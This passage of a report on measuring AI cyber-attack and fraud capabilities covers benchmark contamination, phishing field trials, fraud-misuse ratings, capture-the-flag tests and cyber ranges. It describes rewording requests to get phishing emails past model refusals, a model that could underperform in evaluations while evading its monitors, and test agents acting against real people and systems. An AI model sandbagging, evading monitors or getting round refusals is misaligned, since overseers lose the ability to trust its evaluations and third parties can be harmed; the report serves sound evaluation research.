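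Suryanto and colleagues trained their own security model, also called RedSage. To keep their test questions out of its training data, they removed every training example whose question scored above 0.9 for similarity in meaning to a test question. The removed examples came to 0.31% of the training data, or about 3% of the benchmark's size, so overlap can arise by accident even when researchers produce the training data and the test separately. The filter did not remove the source documents, which were used for both the training data and the test, so RedSage still had an advantage on the test. The advantage was probably modest, since RedSage beat Qwen3-8B by 3.9 percentage points on that test and by an average of 5.6 points across the older benchmarks.

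A new exam offers a rough check on the older ones, because existing models cannot have trained on it. GPT-5 came first on both the new RedSage questions and CyberMetric, followed by Qwen3-32B, then Qwen3-8B, with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B further down. If contamination had decided the CyberMetric ranking, the two rankings would probably have differed more. Contamination could still have added a few points to every model's score.

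### Saturation

CyberMetric is saturated, which means models score so high that it can no longer distinguish good ones from better ones. GPT-4o scored 93.4% on the 500 checked questions in 2024, and GPT-5, a much stronger model, later scored 95.6%. That difference of 2.2 percentage points, or 11 questions, is smaller than the changes of up to 3 or 4 points that Tihanyi and colleagues saw between runs of the same model.

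Small models have nearly caught up too. A version of RedSage with eight billion parameters scored 93.8% on the same questions, slightly more than GPT-4o. The researchers gave it five worked examples first, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, anyone can now download a model that answers textbook security questions about as well as the best commercial model of 2024. A new model that scores 96% therefore adds very little to the baseline resources.

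GPT-5 scores around 75% on both CTIBench tasks in the table, so scores can still rise. It is hard to know how much, because no model can score 100% if some of the official answers are wrong.

### Willingness, accuracy and likely impact

Exam questions do not resemble what an attacker would type into a chatbot. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) wrote 100 requests meant to be closer to real use, based on ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques kept by the American non-profit MITRE. Each request was for one small piece of help, such as fixing a short program, in neutral words that a system administrator might also use. They also wrote an "intent" for each request, a version that made the malicious purpose plain.

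They gave both versions to three leading models of 2024, five times each, and measured how often the models agreed to help. For the neutral requests, they also measured how often the answers were correct.

| Model | Helped when the intent was plain | Helped with the neutral request | Correct on the neutral request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64% | 93% | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 68% | 99% | 52% |
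| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81% | 90% | 33% |

The same models helped with only 8–34% of cybercrime requests from HarmBench, an older test with much cruder wording. Crudely worded tests therefore make models look far more cautious than they are with a user who words requests a little carefully. Lukošiūtė and Swanda did not recommend more refusals, because the neutral requests are often legitimate and a model cannot tell who is asking.

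They then asked how much harm this help was likely to do, which depends on whether attackers would use it and what they would gain. They concluded that the risk was moderate, though someone who looked only at the figures for willingness and accuracy might have been much more worried. A chatbot that is right half the time lets attackers work somewhat faster and learn known techniques sooner, but it does not let complete beginners carry out a whole attack, nor does it make attacks dramatically cheaper or create new kinds of attack.

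The case for looking beyond test scores is persuasive, but the verdict rests partly on judgement. The researchers measured willingness and accuracy, but they supported their conclusions about attackers' behaviour with argument alone. The test was also small, with only three requests about reconnaissance and none about first breaking into a system or moving between machines. A program marked many answers by looking for expected words, so it may have failed some good ones.

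Their verdict also reflects the models of 2024. They expected accuracy to rise, and said they might worry more if an open model without safety training did much better on their requests, because it might then help beginners more than they had assumed. Open models have since become much better at security exams, but exam scores cannot show how well these models would do on the 100 requests.

The help in this study is also hard to classify. Most of the requests concern techniques described in a public catalogue, so the source test would put the help at the low level. But a model that repairs an attacker's program is helping to carry out an attack, so the function test would put that help higher.

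### Wrong, outdated and invented answers

The 100 requests also indicate how often chatbots get security questions wrong. If refusals counted as wrong answers, as the researchers' definition of accuracy implies, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave about 38 incorrect answers per 100 requests, GPT-4 about 47 and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 57. The marking program may have missed some valid answers, but users of these models still had to be able to spot bad ones.

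Newer models also have trouble with vulnerability details. In one CTIBench task, the model reads the description of a published vulnerability and names the kind of programming mistake behind it. GPT-5 was wrong about 26% of the time and Qwen3-8B 46%. The best versions of RedSage were wrong on 21–23% of the vulnerabilities, so specialized training can matter more than size on this task. These models had the description in front of them and would presumably do worse from memory.

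Some answers are wrong because they are out of date. For decades, many guidelines recommended changing passwords every 30 days. The American standards institute NIST now advises against this unless there is evidence that someone has stolen the password. Tihanyi and colleagues found that most models still gave the old advice, which appears in far more of their training text. Answer keys also go out of date. The official answer to a CyberMetric question about the most widely used web server was right in 2015 but wrong by 2024, so a model with current knowledge would have lost a mark.

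A model's knowledge of vulnerabilities goes out of date quickly, because new ones appear every day and the advice on old ones changes. Its training data doesn't include notices that software makers published after its training ended. If the model answers a question about one anyway, it may invent a version number or describe a different flaw.

Open questions can reveal when a model invents an answer, which multiple-choice exams cannot do because the question's author supplies every wrong answer. Suryanto and colleagues wrote 240 open questions and had another model judge the replies. Most of the small models they tested answered only 40–51% correctly, although models of this kind had scored 71–80% on the multiple-choice questions. Guessing explains only part of the drop, since correcting for it lowers the multiple-choice scores to 62–74%. Some of the remaining gap may come from a difference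 in difficulty, because the two exams asked different questions, but it is also easier to recognise a correct answer than to produce one.

Ordinary scoring may even encourage models to make up answers. Suppose two models each know 60 answers out of 100. One admits that it does not know the other 40 and scores 60%. The other guesses and scores about 70%, so it looks better although it is less honest. Subtracting a third of a mark for each wrong answer would remove the advantage, because the guesser would lose 10 marks for its 30 mistakes and also end up at 60%. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection similarly argues that rewarding accuracy alone helps explain why models answer confidently when they are unsure. Reflection trained Beam to say when it did not know.

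xAI has also made progress in matching its models' confidence to their accuracy. On a general exam of very hard questions, it found that the typical gap between the two fell from 0.58 for Grok 4 to 0.19 for Grok 4.20. The exam was not about security, but a model with a smaller gap should invent fewer vulnerabilities.

Web search should help most with recent facts. A model with search can copy the affected versions from the software maker's notice instead of recalling them. Tihanyi and colleagues suggested that internet access might be one reason GPT-4 and GPT-4o got the password question right, though recent training data could also explain it. A model with search can still misread a page or choose a bad one, and even the respected sources behind CyberMetric contained mistakes.

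Web search also changes what an exam measures. If the model can search, the exam mostly tests finding and reading information, and the model may find the answer key. Scores from exams without search probably understate how well a chatbot with search can answer questions about recent vulnerabilities.

### From knowledge to action

A high score on a sound exam is good evidence that a model holds a lot of public security knowledge and can pick out the right fact when asked. Any model that explains security notices well needs this ability, so a high score is compatible with the lowest level and every level above it. Li and colleagues considered low scores more informative, because a model that lacks the knowledge probably cannot help much with an attack, whereas a model that has it may still be unable to combine the facts into a sequence of steps.

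Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) shows that a knowledge score can reveal little about practical skill. Meta gave four open models a selection of WMDP's cyber questions and 40 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest knowledge score, 70.5%, but solved the fewest challenges, seven. The model with the lowest knowledge score, gpt-oss-120b at 61.4%, solved the most, eleven. A difference of four challenges could easily be luck, so this doesn't mean that knowledge makes models worse at the challenges.

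Amazon's results are similar. Nova 2.0 Lite did well on the exams, but Krishna and colleagues found that it could often explain a flaw but not turn that explanation into a working exploit. They judged the model to be below Amazon's critical threshold.

Exam scores are even weaker evidence of how much a model helps people, because a beginner who gets a correct answer from it must still recognise the answer as correct and act on it. Only a trial with people can measure how many beginners do both.

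If developers could remove dangerous knowledge from a model and keep the rest, a high score on ordinary security questions would be more reassuring. Li and colleagues tried this with a method called CUT. In the open model Yi-34B, it lowered the score on WMDP's cyber part from 45.8% to 29.2%, close to what guessing would give. But the score on a standard set of ordinary computer-security questions also fell, from 84% to 46%, so the model lost much of what it would need for harmless, low-level help. In another open model, further training on security text restored the lost WMDP performance. Attackers and defenders rely on much of the same knowledge, so removing it makes a model less useful to both.

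Developers seem to be giving these exams less weight when they judge cyber risk. xAI reported Grok 4.20's score of 91% but based its conclusion on capture-the-flag challenges. For a later model, SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* lists two practical tests under cybersecurity and puts WMDP under biology and chemistry.

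## Tests of generated text in phishing and fraud

Written content is the hardest part of the low level to define, because a deceptive message can be word for word the same as an honest one. Microsoft grades content generation as low and partly automated phishing as medium. In 2023, OpenAI counted even translation for an attacker as low.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) asked models for phishing emails. Most models refused requests that openly mentioned phishing, but rewording the request was usually enough to get the email. The researchers concluded that only the sender's intentions separate a good phishing email from a legitimate one, so stricter refusals would also block ordinary correspondence.

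Because researchers can conclude little from the text alone, some have experts rate how much a model helps a would-be fraudster, and others send the messages to people and count the clicks.

### The AI Security Institute's fraud study

*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, took the first approach. It tested 14 models on romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of executives to trick employees into sending money. The researchers divided each crime into six stages, from planning to reaching more victims, and wrote two fixed requests for each stage, so every test was a conversation of 12 requests. Some conversations were openly criminal, while others asked for the same information under an innocent pretext. The requests also varied by whether the supposed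 criminal was a person without technical skills, a person with them, or an organised group. Police and policy experts checked the scenarios and helped write the marking scales.

In total there were 20,088 evaluations, which the researchers ran five times each. GPT-4.1 marked the responses from 1 to 6 on two scales:

| Score | Actionability (can a criminal use it?) | Information access (does it beat a web search?) |
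|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refusal or no response | Refusal or no response |
| 2 | Generic information | About as good as basic search results |
| 3 | A draft that still needs work | Better organised than manual research |
| 4 | Ready to use | Detailed guidance, with troubleshooting |
| 5–6 | Tools that carry out tasks | Rare insights or predictions |

In the AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, 88.5% of responses scored 1 or 2 on actionability, and 67.5% did on information access. The paper's summary describes most responses as posing the same risk as a basic internet search.

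That fairly describes a typical response, but nobody ran the searches. Experts judged what a search would probably find, and Mai and colleagues list the lack of a direct comparison among their limitations. Nearly a third of responses scored 3 or more on information access, which means they organised information better than manual research would. A persistent user could collect those responses and ignore the rest.

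The study included two "uncensored" models, which are open-weights models trained further to remove their refusals. They produced ready-to-use material or better in 22.5% of responses, compared with 5.6% for all models together. One of them, a version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, had the highest predicted actionability score under the innocent pretext, 3.26. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far more capable model, had the lowest, 1.45. Larger and newer models did not score consistently higher. The low scores therefore seem to come largely from refusals, and are weak evidence of what the models could write if they agreed to help.

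The institute's summary overstates the case by attributing the high-scoring responses "almost entirely" to open-weights models with weakened or removed guardrails. The number of conversations implies 31 model settings, since the researchers ran some models at several levels of reasoning. The two uncensored models had one setting each, or about 6% of the responses. If 22.5% of their responses were ready to use, they would account for only about a quarter of all such material. Much of the rest must have come from models with their usual safeguards. More than half of the settings were versions of Anthropic's Claude, so the overall percentages also depend heavily on how Anthropic trains its models to refuse.

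The innocent pretext also raised scores by an average of 0.86 points for actionability and 1.20 for information access. When the requests were openly criminal, models refused almost all of those about identity theft, which were more technical, and their answers averaged 1.17 for actionability. They gave slightly more actionable answers about romance scams (1.46) and executive impersonation (1.62). Mai and colleagues suggest that the line between legitimate and harmful help is less clear for social manipulation.

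The study covered only text, although many frauds now use generated images and voices, and it tested only simple ways around safeguards. It also left out agents, as MLex's *UK testing finds text-based AI models offer little help for fraud, cybercrime* (2026) noted. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may understate what current models could write without safeguards.

### Simulated victims

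Expert ratings of help do not show whether a message would persuade anyone. Meta researchers tried to measure persuasion in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) by having one model play an attacker and another play a victim with an invented job, interests and background. Over several messages, the attacker tried to win the victim's trust and get them to do something unsafe. The researchers ran 250 cases for each model and used versions of Meta's Llama 3 without refusal training, so that refusals would not hide the models' ability.

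A judging model scored all the cases, and four people scored ten cases per model without knowing which model had produced them. On a scale from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), the human graders gave GPT-4 Turbo an average of 2.90, Llama 3 405B 2.62 and Mixtral 8x22B 1.53. Wan and colleagues concluded that Llama 3 could help scale up moderately convincing spear phishing, but was unlikely to add risk beyond that of models already available.

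The human and automated scores had a correlation of 0.89, so the judging model rated persuasive writing much as the human graders did. This agreement does not show that simulated victims behave like real ones. A real employee may be busy, may never open the message, or may ask a colleague about it. Wan and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The comparison also included no human attacker, so the scores cannot show whether a fraudster would do better with the model than without it.

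### What real recipients clicked

Heiding and colleagues sent emails to 101 volunteers, mostly recruited around universities, who had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails and learned only afterwards that the study was about phishing. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. The first received an ordinary scam email, the second an email by human experts, and the third emails that an AI tool had researched and written for each person. The fourth also received emails from the AI tool, but a person could correct the tool's work before it was sent. The researchers reported the same click rates in a journal article, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026).

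*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, much larger trial, which targeted 7,741 staff at a German university as part of their compulsory security training. The staff did not give individual consent and could not opt out, but the university announced the training beforehand, and its staff council and data protection office approved it. A phishing researcher wrote 100 individual emails by hand, spending five minutes researching and two minutes writing each one. Small models running on the team's own computers wrote 3,310 more from the same kind of public information. The remaining staff received one of two generic emails.

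| Type of email | Heiding and colleagues: clicked | Czybik and colleagues: clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by people | 12% | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | Not tested | 3.7% |
| Targeted, written by people | 54% | 24.2% |
| Targeted, written by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Targeted, written by AI and checked by a person | 56% | Not tested |

The two trials appear to disagree about whether AI matches a skilled person. The smaller one is weak evidence that it does, because each group had only about 25 people. The 95% confidence interval runs from AI doing about 28 percentage points worse than human experts to 27 points better. The comparison was also uneven, because the experts wrote one email about research positions for their whole group, while the AI tailored each message to one person.

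In the German trial, both the researcher and the models tailored their emails, and the researcher did much better. Only 99 of the handwritten emails arrived, but even the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, about 17%, is well above the models' rate. However, the largest model had only 14 billion parameters, and an informal trial with ChatGPT produced better profiles of the targets. The results are therefore consistent if small models of that period performed much worse than an expert and stronger ones came closer.

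Other trials also had mixed results. Czybik and colleagues report that in an earlier trial with 112 people, *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), emails by GPT-4 reached click rates of up to 44%, compared with up to 79% for emails that people wrote using established persuasion techniques. *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) tested messages that seemed to come from inside a university with about 9,000 employees. AI-written messages worked about as well as those by communications professionals, and better when they referred to current events.

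In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent one to three AI-written phishing emails to each of 108 older people who had volunteered for a study of email behaviour. Twelve of them (11%) clicked on a link. The trial had no human-written emails for comparison, so it shows that AI-written phishing can work on older people but not that it works better than phishing written by humans.

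Clicks also overstate the harm, since someone who opens a link may still leave before entering a password or sending money. All the human writers in these trials were fluent, so the results do not measure how much translation helps a fraudster who does not know the victim's language, although that may be one of the larger benefits.

### How much personal details add

Czybik and colleagues report that AI personalisation almost tripled the click rate, from 3.7% to 10.0%. *AI Goes Phishing*, an announcement from BIFOLD, one of the research institutes involved, gives the increase as 2.4 times, which matches a comparison with the human-written generic email.

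Both figures probably overstate the effect. The personalised emails went only to staff with public information online, while most of the generic ones went to staff without any. The researchers also sent generic emails to some staff with public information, who clicked more often than those without, at about 7% for the AI-written email and 5% for the human-written one. Among staff with public information, personalisation seems to have raised clicks by a factor of 1.5 to 2. These estimates are rough because they come from about 300 people for each generic email.

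More information did not make the emails more persuasive. Staff about whom the most information was public clicked on 6.3% of the personalised emails, compared with over 12% for other staff, and only slightly more often than similar staff clicked on generic ones. When the models had a lot of material, they paraphrased more and strayed from the facts about the person. An attacker may therefore not gain much from a model that collects every public fact about a target.

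Surveys help explain why details about the recipient can make a phishing email more or less convincing. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), Francia, Hansen and colleagues showed 180 American workers simulated phishing emails with four levels of detail about their jobs. The workers knew what the emails were. With each extra level, the odds of a worker saying they would open the link rose by 28%, roughly doubling from the lowest level to the highest. Details that matched a worker's routine made an email more convincing, while wrong or vague ones made it suspicious. In another user study, *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants also tended to find personalised emails less suspicious. Opinions in a survey are weaker evidence than clicks, because people who are looking for deception read more carefully than they do at work.

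For the low level, the most useful result is that the generic AI email in the German trial did about as well as the human one. The AI-written text gave a fraudster little beyond what an old template would provide. The gain came from finding facts about thousands of people and tailoring a message to each, which is closer to the automation that Microsoft rates as medium. The models that did this were small enough to run on a single graphics processor, so a model's general ability is a poor guide to whether it belongs at the low or medium level.

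### Cost and volume

The institute's study and the field trials can all be right because they measure different things. Mai and colleagues rated the help that models gave, often after safeguards had stopped them from helping. The field trials measured the effect of messages that researchers had already managed to produce. Neither measures how many messages a criminal would send, which depends largely on cost:

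clicks = (budget ÷ cost per message) × click rate

In a hypothetical example, a gang has $1,000 and each message costs $1 to prepare, mostly in wages. It sends 1,000 messages and 5% of recipients click, which gives 50 clicks at $20 each. A model then cuts the cost to 10 cents per message without making the messages more persuasive. The same budget now pays for 10,000 messages and 500 clicks, at $2 each. A trial that measured the click rate would find no uplift, because the rate is still 5%, even though ten times as many people click.

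Lower costs can also make an unprofitable fraud profitable. If one click in 50 leads to a theft of $500, a click is worth $10 on average. A gang that spends $20 to get each click loses $10 per click and would presumably give up. If each click costs $2 instead, the gang makes $8.

In the German trial, writing by hand took seven minutes per email, while the models took about 45 seconds and cost about 3 cents. At $5.47 an hour, the average Russian wage that Heiding and colleagues use in their economic analysis, seven minutes of work costs about 64 cents. Each click would then cost about $2.60 by hand and 30 cents with the models, even though the models' emails were clicked less than half as often. These figures leave out the work of building the system, which matters less as the number of messages grows.

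Heiding and colleagues estimate that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable, but this estimate is uncertain. They had no data on how often a click leads to a theft, so they used rates from legitimate online marketing, between 0.6% and 7.9%. Depending on the rate, a phisher who could otherwise earn an average American wage would make anywhere from a loss of $11 an hour to a profit of $310 an hour with fully automated phishing. They also assume that human experts spend 30 minutes on each message, although in the trial one message went to all 24 people in the group. That is just over a minute per recipient, about the same as they allow for the AI. They argue, reasonably, that one message would not suit a larger and more varied group, but the trial did not test this.

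Sending more messages does not always produce more victims. The gang in the example may run out of addresses or have only enough people to follow up 100 clicks. In that case, the model cuts the cost of 100 clicks from $2,000 to $200, but thefts do not rise tenfold.

A model that can also carry on the conversation could remove the shortage of staff. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied scams in which criminals build a romantic relationship and then propose a fake investment. From interviews with 145 insiders, they estimated that 87% of the labour is routine conversation that a model could take over. In a week-long experiment, participants who did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI agent complied with 46% of the agent's requests and 18% of the human operators' requests. The institute rated most of the help with romance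 scams as low, but it measured the advice and materials that models gave a criminal, not how well a model could replace the criminal in the conversation.

Large phishing campaigns tend to reuse sender names and web addresses, which defenders can sometimes use to filter them out. Individually written text gives a filter less to recognise. When Czybik and colleagues ran 3,949 of their emails through the university's commercial filter, it flagged one. Language models may be better at detecting phishing. In a test by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms on 18 legitimate ones. With so few legitimate emails, however, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 15%, which would be far too high for an office that receives thousands of emails a day.

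## Tests of planning and carrying out attacks

To place a model at the low level, assessors must show that it cannot meaningfully plan or carry out an attack, so the tests it fails matter most.

One success shows that a model can do a task, but repeated failures only limit how often it could succeed. If a model fails a challenge in ten independent attempts, its success rate could still be as high as 26%, because a model with that rate would fail all ten about 5% of the time. An attacker using such a model could keep trying until one attempt worked.

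Planning is especially hard to test separately. Most automated tests reward a completed break-in, so a model that made a good plan but mistyped the commands would fail. A failed test is therefore better evidence that a model cannot execute an attack than that it cannot plan one. *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*, by Irregular, a company that builds attack tests for AI developers, lists the skills worth testing. It leaves out planning because planning is not specific to security, although it notes that weak planning often holds models back. The list does include building a detailed picture of a target from public sources, which supports the Frontier Model Forum's stricter view of requests like the water company summary.

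### Capture-the-flag challenges

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model gets a goal, a description of the setting and some tools, and works until it finds a hidden string or reaches a limit on time, commands or tokens. Scoring is easy because a program only has to check for the string.

The format comes from human competitions, and some developers have entered their models in them. Anthropic reported that its model Claude solved nothing in the April 2025 qualifying round for DEF CON, one of the hardest contests. In a contest between technology companies that June, Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and was fourth of about 180 teams. It solved only two more over the next two days and finished 39th.

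*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) gave models partial credit for reaching checkpoints within each challenge, which shows how close they came when they failed. The best model reached 35% of the checkpoints on average, and models did worst where they had to discover something unusual or adapt over a long time. Partial credit is useful at the lowest capability level because a model that completes half of an attack could still help a person who can do the other half.

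The score also depends on how many attempts count. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a model gets credit for a professional-level challenge if it succeeds at least once in 12 attempts. On CVE-Bench, a set of real vulnerabilities in web applications, the score is instead the success rate of single attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then:

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

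A model that succeeds on 10% of its attempts would score 10% under the single-attempt rule and 72% under the 12-attempt rule. The 12-attempt rule suits an attacker who can retry without anyone noticing. OpenAI uses single attempts on CVE-Bench partly because repeated failures could alert a defender.

Most challenges also give the model a narrow target, which real attackers have to find for themselves. In Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, three leading models of 2025 attempted ten challenges based on real vulnerabilities. The models did very well when the task was specific, but with a wider, more realistic scope they solved fewer challenges and cost 2 to 2.5 times as much to run.

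### Cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model has to complete a whole attack chain. The ranges built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) start just after an attacker has gained access to the network. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI records how many steps a model completes and how many tokens it uses, so it can measure progress even when a model doesn't finish.

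Ranges test planning better than single challenges do, because the model has to choose its next step and use what it has already found. They are still easier to attack than a well-run company network. AISI's early ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alert. OpenAI points out that its ranges also lack the clutter of a network that people have used for years, which makes the best route easier to find.

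These simplifications matter more at the top of the scale than at the bottom. A model that fails an easy range would presumably also fail against a defended company, so failure is good evidence that the model is at the low level, provided it had suitable tools and was really trying. Success is less informative about high capability, because a model that completes an easy range might still fail against the company.

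### Failures caused by the test

The software around a model, often called a scaffold, gives it instructions and tools and feeds the results back to it. For AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, researchers spent two weeks improving the scaffold of a leading model. This raised the model's score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points without any change to the model. With the best scaffold, the model needed only about 13% as many tokens to reach a 25% success rate. A test with a poor scaffold or a small token budget could therefore underestimate a model's ability.

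Refusals can also hide a model's ability, as they seem to have done in AISI's fraud study. Assessors can avoid this by testing a version without safeguards. In its biology tests, OpenAI instead counts refusals as successes when deciding whether a model has reached a threshold.

A model could also fail on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company's model GPT-6 Astra could underperform in evaluations without its monitors noticing. Researchers had pushed the model to evade the monitors, so this is not evidence that it underperforms unprompted. Still, it means assessors cannot rely on such monitors alone to confirm that a failure is genuine.

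Tests can also overstate an agent's ability. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, discovered that agents had found a solution to one challenge in a configuration file, where someone had left it by accident. The agents deserved credit for searching the files, but they had not shown the skill the challenge was supposed to measure.

Better tools make a test more realistic but also riskier. AISI paused its most dangerous cyber tests after agents with internet access acted against real people and systems. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes the tighter controls AISI introduced before resuming most of its testing.

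### Google DeepMind's 50 challenges

A high score matters most on tasks that hold attackers back. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main risk from AI is that it could make attack stages that used to take months or rare expertise much quicker and easier. The Google DeepMind team studied more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven common types of attack, including phishing and malware. It then used records of real break-ins and experts' cost estimates to find the bottlenecks, the stages that are hardest for attackers.

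The team tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 challenges related to these bottlenecks. The challenges came from the private library of Pattern Labs (now Irregular), so the model was less likely to have seen them in training. The model could run up to 30 commands per challenge.

| Difficulty | What the challenge requires | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Strawman | Following simple instructions | 2 of 2 |
| Easy | Using a common vulnerability in a new setting | 4 of 8 |
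| Medium | Several steps, such as combining vulnerabilities | 4 of 28 |
| Hard | Several insights and difficult implementation | 1 of 12 |

The success rate was 40% for avoiding detection, 30% for developing malware, 11% for reconnaissance and 6% for exploiting vulnerabilities. Each figure probably comes from only a few challenges, so the order is uncertain. Still, the low score for reconnaissance is interesting because it is the attack stage closest to help with public security information. A model may be good at summarising public web pages but bad at investigating a network with tools.

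Many of the failures involved small mistakes, such as mistyping a command, inventing a command option or repeatedly trying minor variations of an idea that did not work. Small mistakes matter a great deal in a long task. If a model gets each command right 95% of the time and cannot recover from an error, it will complete 30 commands in a row only 21% of the time. At 99% per command, it will succeed 74% of the time. Real agents can often correct their mistakes, but the example shows how a slightly more reliable model could suddenly start passing long tests.

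Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model did not give attackers breakthrough capabilities and that current AI mainly increased attackers' speed and scale. That conclusion concerns the upper levels. The same results are harder to classify at the lower boundary, because a model that solves half of the easy challenges can already carry out simple attacks in a laboratory. It is debatable whether it does so "meaningfully", in Microsoft's sense.

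### From low to Critical in two years

OpenAI rated the cyber capability of its main 2024 models, including GPT-4o and o1, as low. It dropped the low rating in April 2025, shortly before its models began to improve quickly on attack tests. Axios reported in *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* that GPT-5 scored 27% on OpenAI's capture-the-flag test in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. Fouad Matin of OpenAI told Axios that the main reason for concern was the models' ability to work for long periods, but that defenders would easily catch the resulting brute-force attacks.

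OpenAI described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as very capable in cybersecurity but still below High. The first model it treated as High was GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026. This was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its tests (professional-level challenges, CVE-Bench and a set of cyber ranges). OpenAI considered passing all three necessary for a High grade but not sufficient. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High, and applied the safeguards as a precaution. Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, making the stronger claim that it was the first model that "hits" High.

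GPT-5.3-Codex differed little from GPT-5.2-Codex on two of the three tests. It did no better on the professional challenges, and it scored 90% against 87% on CVE-Bench. That is about three extra successes in 102 attempts (34 challenges with three attempts at each), which could be luck. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough. Models close to a threshold can get different grades even if they are about equally useful to an attacker.

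AISI's results show a similar rise across several companies' models. In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9% of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, which need less than a year of human experience. The best models in its trends report, which covers models released up to October 2025, completed 50%. In 2025, AISI tested the first model that could complete an expert-level task, which usually needs more than ten years of human experience.

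AISI also estimates a "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025, it estimated that the time horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then considerably exceeded even this faster trend.

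Mythos Preview completed the whole attack chain in The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three. On separate challenges at AISI's highest difficulty level, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Today. GPT-5.5 took under 11 minutes to solve one task that might take an expert about 12 hours.

Chris Meserole, who leads the Frontier Model Forum, told the US Congress in June 2026 that these models were not a sudden jump. His testimony, *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), cited an early-2025 forecast that the best model would score 87% on a software engineering benchmark by early 2026. Mythos Preview scored 93%, which he considered only slightly above the trend. But a small gain near the top of a scale can be a large improvement, since going from 87% to 93% cuts the failure rate nearly in half, from 13% to 7%. AISI's cyber results are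 also more relevant to attacks than a general programming test.

OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical by September 2026. It defines a Critical model as one that can either find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected real systems without human help, or invent and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal.

An outside test partly supports that grade. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Astra found several zero-days, but neither model solved any challenge at the top difficulty level. Irregular saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets", so the grade depends partly on how well protected a system must be to count as hardened. Astra was also no better than Sol at avoiding detection. Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges but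 only 30% of the medium ones, which suggests that human experts' judgments of difficulty don't reliably predict what a model will find difficult.

AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, was meant to challenge models for longer than it did. Earlier ranges deliberately included a weak path for models to find, but this one had none and followed many good security practices. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the designers spent five months on Zero Energy.

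| Model | Completed runs that solved Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so members of the public would not get the same results. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that nobody was defending the network and that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. These caveats matter for predicting what would happen at a real company, but they do not affect the lower boundary, because a model that breaks into a secured network without help is far above the low level.

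### RAND's re-test

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, the strongest model of spring 2026, so few attackers had access to it. RAND's re-test in June 2026 is more informative about ordinary users because it used models that anyone could buy.

For the re-test, RAND ran Claude Code with Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. People in the original trial had struggled with the same challenges for up to eight hours, even with help from 2025 chatbots. The agent finished each challenge in less than an hour without expert guidance, at a total cost of less than $20. The researchers gave it simple instructions that contained no meaningful security knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

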